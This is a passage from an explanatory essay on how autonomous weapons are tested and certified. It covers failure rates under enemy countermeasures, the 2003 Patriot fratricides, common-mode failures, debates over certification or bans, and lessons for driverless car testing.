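Suppose a weapon fails in 1% of ordinary engagements and in 40% of engagements where a certain kind of netting covers the target. If netting appears in 1% of engagements, the overall failure rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 1.4%. If the enemy then discovers that netting works and uses it more often, the overall failure rate will rise toward 40%.

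| Share of engagements with netting | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 20.5% |
| 100% | 40% |

A trial of 1,000 engagements with the original mix of targets would typically produce 14 failures, which gives a 95% upper bound of 2.2% on the failure rate. That bound is correct for the mix in the trial, but the same weapon would fail nine times as often in a war where half the targets have netting. More trials with the original mix would only bring the bound closer to 1.4%.

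Testers could have found the weakness in the same data by counting failures separately for each condition. About ten of the 1,000 engagements would have involved netting, and four of those would have failed. Ten trials are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely (the 95% interval is 12% to 74%), but four failures are enough to justify more trials with netting.

If the enemy can choose the mix of conditions, the average failure rate matters less than the highest rate among the conditions the enemy can create. Testers should then run enough trials in each condition, however rare it is in peacetime. Showing with 95% confidence that a system is at least 95% reliable in a given condition takes 59 trials without a failure, or 1,180 trials for 20 conditions. To have 95% confidence that the system is that reliable in all 20 conditions at once, testers need 117 trials per condition without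 a failure, or 2,340 in total. The enemy may still create a condition that was not tested.

Wood points out that military testing is never really complete, because adversaries keep looking for ways to undermine a weapon. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, suggests measuring how fast an enemy can find a new weakness and how fast the weapon's developers can counter it. Suppose the enemy finds a new weakness 30 days after each fix, and each weakness raises the failure rate from 1.4% to 20.5% until the developers fix it. If a fix takes 10 days, the weapon is vulnerable a quarter of the time and fails in about 6% of engagements overall. If a fix takes 60 days, the overall failure rate is about 14%. The weapon's reliability therefore depends partly on how fast its developers fix weaknesses, which a test of a single version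 can't measure.

The enemy has limits too. Netting costs money and may slow the tanks, and no army can arrange fog whenever it wants. Testers can use these limits to decide which conditions to test most, but they need good intelligence about what the enemy can do.

### Which methods still work

Zero-failure bounds hold for weapons as long as testers state the conditions and the enemy doesn't change them. They are most useful for parts that the enemy can hardly affect, such as the engine or the fuze, and least useful for target recognition.

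Conservative Bayesian inference can reuse old evidence only if the assessor is confident that the new conditions are no more dangerous. An assessor can rarely be confident of that for a weapon, because the enemy tries to make conditions worse. Evidence from earlier versions or wars therefore carries over poorly, except for evidence about the parts that the enemy can't affect.

Importance sampling depends on knowing how often each situation occurs in normal use. Testers can estimate this for cars from recorded traffic, but they have no such record for a future enemy, whose behaviour will depend on how the weapon performs. Simulation can still show, for example, that the weapon fails in 40% of engagements with netting. Testers can then weight the same runs differently for each enemy they consider plausible and report the range of failure rates. Reporting a range is more honest than reporting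 a single rate, though the range depends on which enemies they think of.

Paired correction requires real trials drawn at random from the conditions of use. A test range can provide real tanks, weather and cameras, so testers can measure and correct errors in how a simulator represents them. But a colleague plays the enemy in a range trial, so pairing can only make the simulated enemy behave more like that colleague, who may not act as a real enemy would.

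Safety cases carry over best, because they don't depend on how often each situation occurs. Engineers can list the enemy's likely countermeasures among the doubts that could defeat a claim, and set a date to recheck them. A safety case for an autonomous system is still harder to make than one for most equipment. Tate and Sparrow (2018) point out in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* that a marksman can demonstrate hitting a small target, but nobody can demonstrate that something will never happen. They conclude that developers will need evidence that convinces people outside the programme that unidentified catastrophic risks are extremely rare.

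Staged release also works for weapons, within limits. Porter and colleagues recommend it for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly, and compare it to the training of junior doctors. The military would first field the least risky function under supervision. Meanwhile, the weapon would record what it would have done with its riskier functions, and testers would use those records to decide what to allow next. In peacetime, though, a weapon could pass every stage without meeting an enemy who is trying to fool it. When a war starts, conditions change suddenly for every unit in the war zone at once.

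### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Early on 23 March, local time, a Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew fired, killing the two airmen aboard. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

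A series of operational tests before the Iraq war had revealed Patriot's main weakness. Its software sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked, according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory. The Army assumed that crews would make up for these errors, but Hawley found that testers had never checked this. Patriot also relied on an electronic system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. *Patriot System Performance* (2005), by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, says this system performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises.

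The mix of objects in the sky over Iraq was very different from the one Patriot was designed for. The Board considered largely automatic operation suitable for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The batteries hit two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. Because there were so few missiles, those two made up 18% of the 11 American engagements. At the same error rate per sortie, a war with 1,000 missiles and 1,000 sorties would probably have had no such incident.

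Patriot did well at its intended task, as all nine missile engagements were successes or probable successes. But even that record depends on the definition of failure, because the Board counted only the missiles that threatened areas Patriot was assigned to defend. Iraq fired several others that Patriot never targeted, and the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that the Army didn't fully explain why.

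The British inquiry into the Tornado, published as the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes. The battery's software used very broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, because they covered types from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew couldn't see the full picture of the airspace. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice at recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.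 They had about a minute to decide according to the Ministry of Defence, but under ten seconds according to Hawley.

Accounts of the second shooting differ. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command found that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for a missile, and that each one's report made the others more confident. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), the missile on the screen was a false signal, probably caused by electromagnetic interference, and the operator then switched the battery to "ready" without realising that it was in automatic mode and would fire.

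If Central Command is right, the crews treated three reports as independent, although the reports probably shared a cause, such as one misleading radar signal. Butler and Finelli's warning about separately written programs also applies to separate crews.

Scharre sees the shootings as "normal accidents", which are bound to happen eventually in complex systems that leave little time for correction. Hawley's evidence supports a more hopeful view, at least of testing. At one wrong engagement per 20,000 sorties, testers would have needed about 60,000 sorties for a 95% chance of seeing one. They could not have measured that rate. They did see the misclassified tracks and poor identification that led to the wrong engagements, but the Army failed to act on these findings.

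The Army was slow to learn even after the war. Hawley's team later observed a test of upgraded Patriot software and again saw simulated attacks on friendly aircraft, under conditions similar to those in Iraq. The request to release the upgrade mostly left out the crews' problems. Hawley suggests this was partly because the Army's testers classed soldiers' performance as a support issue and concentrated on the hardware and software.

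### Identical weapons failing together

Scharre's main argument is that many autonomous weapons could fail at the same time. Different people in the same situation make different mistakes, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one at once. Autonomous weapons of one type run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them. Even if they make fewer mistakes than people on average, a shared flaw could lead them to attack friendly troops or civilians across a whole front.

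Suppose an army has 100 weapons, and each has a 1% chance per day of attacking a wrong target. If they fail independently, there is one wrong attack a day on average, and a day with ten or more comes about once in 13 million days. If all 100 respond to the same trigger, which occurs on one day in 100, the average is still one a day, but the wrong attacks come 100 at a time. Testers who try one weapon at a time would get the same results in both cases. To tell the cases apart, they would have to expose many weapons to the same conditions or work out from the design what could trigger them all.

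Fighter jets have already had such a failure. In 2007, a group of F-22s flying across the Pacific lost navigation and other systems when they crossed the international date line, though the pilots got home safely. The date line was well known, but no test had revealed what the software would do there.

Scharre proposes judging a weapon by the damage it could do before someone can stop it. The damage depends on the weapon's ammunition, speed, range and flying time, and on how many others of its type are in use. A Harpy can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours looking for radars, but it can destroy only one. A drone with the same targeting software and six missiles could make the same targeting mistake six times. An army can therefore limit the harm from a flaw it hasn't found by launching fewer weapons at once or giving each one less ammunition.

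But people and software differ less than Scharre suggests. Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same system, and in Central Command's account three separate teams agreed on the same error. With shared software, one good fix can also protect every copy. Driverless fleets can fail together too, as the San Francisco power cut showed, but a stationary taxi usually does less harm than a weapon that keeps firing. Waymo could also pause its service, while an army in battle may not be able to do without its weapons.

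### Certify, confine or ban

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot who has also studied self-driving cars, thinks the debate about autonomous weapons puts too much weight on human control. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019), she argues that people can't exercise meaningful control over an attack when they are under time pressure and have too much information. She wants "meaningful human certification" instead, and weapons that make fewer mistakes than people. She says some weapons can already reliably hit fixed targets that people have chosen and mapped in advance, but weapons for changing surroundings are not ready.

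Cummings has since taken a firmer position on generative AI. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) calls for a ban on using it to guide or control weapons until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations (confident false outputs). This fits the earlier proposal, since nobody can sensibly certify a weapon without knowing when it is likely to fail. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes making certification a condition of winning a contract, with a standard document listing the system's known failure modes.

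The Tornado case supports Cummings's doubts about human control, because the crew approved the attack. People also make such mistakes without fully autonomous weapons. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment before the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American fighters in December 2024, hitting one. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and that an American aircraft brought down an F-16 in December. But Scharre makes a good case for human control. People failed to prevent the first Patriot shooting, but they could stop the batteries afterwards, and a fully autonomous version might have kept firing at friendly aircraft.

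A certificate also goes out of date, because it covers one version of a weapon against the countermeasures that testers knew about. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* therefore calls for repeating parts of the testing whenever a weapon moves to a new environment. Certification helps only if someone can refuse to grant it. Patriot's testers had found that the system misclassified tracks, but the Army sent it to war anyway.

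Others think testing is good enough for narrow tasks, above all defence against missiles. Wood notes that critics seldom object to tested systems such as the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships. Scharre describes C-RAM, a land-based system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at American bases. This task is much easier to test than hunting tanks, because incoming rounds follow predictable paths, the defended area is small, and testers can fire real rounds at an empty base. C-RAM also marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft automatically, and a person checks each target before the system fires.

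Patriot also had a narrow task and did it well, but its worst errors involved aircraft it wasn't there to shoot at. A task is narrow enough to test only if both the target and everything else that might enter the area are predictable. A gun on a ship in an empty ocean comes close to meeting this condition, but the same gun near a busy airport doesn't. An enemy can make even the ocean less predictable by sending decoys along with the missiles.

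In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross went further, recommending that states prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, and limit the others by type of target, area, duration and situation of use. Its reasoning is partly legal, since a commander who can't predict what a weapon will hit can't make sure the attack is lawful.

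*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) replies that unpredictability doesn't necessarily make a weapon unacceptable if its use is restricted enough, but would still ban weapons that no person supervises. Scharre adds that a complex weapon may behave predictably in most conditions even though nobody can verify its behaviour in all of them. If so, the Red Cross's rule, read strictly, would cover almost every complex weapon, so its scope depends heavily on how "sufficiently" is interpreted.

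Testers could give that word a meaning for particular conditions, such as 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 attacks will hit a wrong target. The Red Cross and Cummings would then disagree less than they first seem to, because both would reject a weapon whose failures nobody can predict. The Red Cross's limits on place and time would also help testers, because a weapon allowed to operate only in a small area for an hour would encounter fewer untested situations. An enemy inside that area could still put up netting, so the certificate would need regular renewal.

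### What carmakers can learn from weapons testers

Carmakers already use some military methods. One is failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each part of a design could fail and what would follow. The US military set out a procedure for it in 1949, and Ford brought it into car design in the 1970s.

They could also copy the practice of asking a separate team to defeat the system. Such a team might put misleading signs beside a test road, block a taxi with traffic cones or flood the remote assistants with requests. Flooding the assistants could have revealed the backlog that stopped Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut. These tests would show how pranks or unlucky circumstances could disrupt the fleet, though they wouldn't give a crash rate.

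Operational tests with typical users would also be useful. Hawley criticized the Patriot tests for treating the crew's performance as secondary, and his criticism also applies to any driverless service that relies on remote staff. A test of the whole service would measure how often remote staff make errors like the one about the school bus in Austin, for instance at the end of a shift with many cars waiting, and would count these errors as failures of the service.

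Porter and colleagues compare an enemy's speed with the developers'. An adaptation for cars could record the time from the first report of a fault to a fix that has been shown to work. That time is still unknown for the school-bus fault, because a year after Waymo's update, NHTSA was examining whether it had worked.
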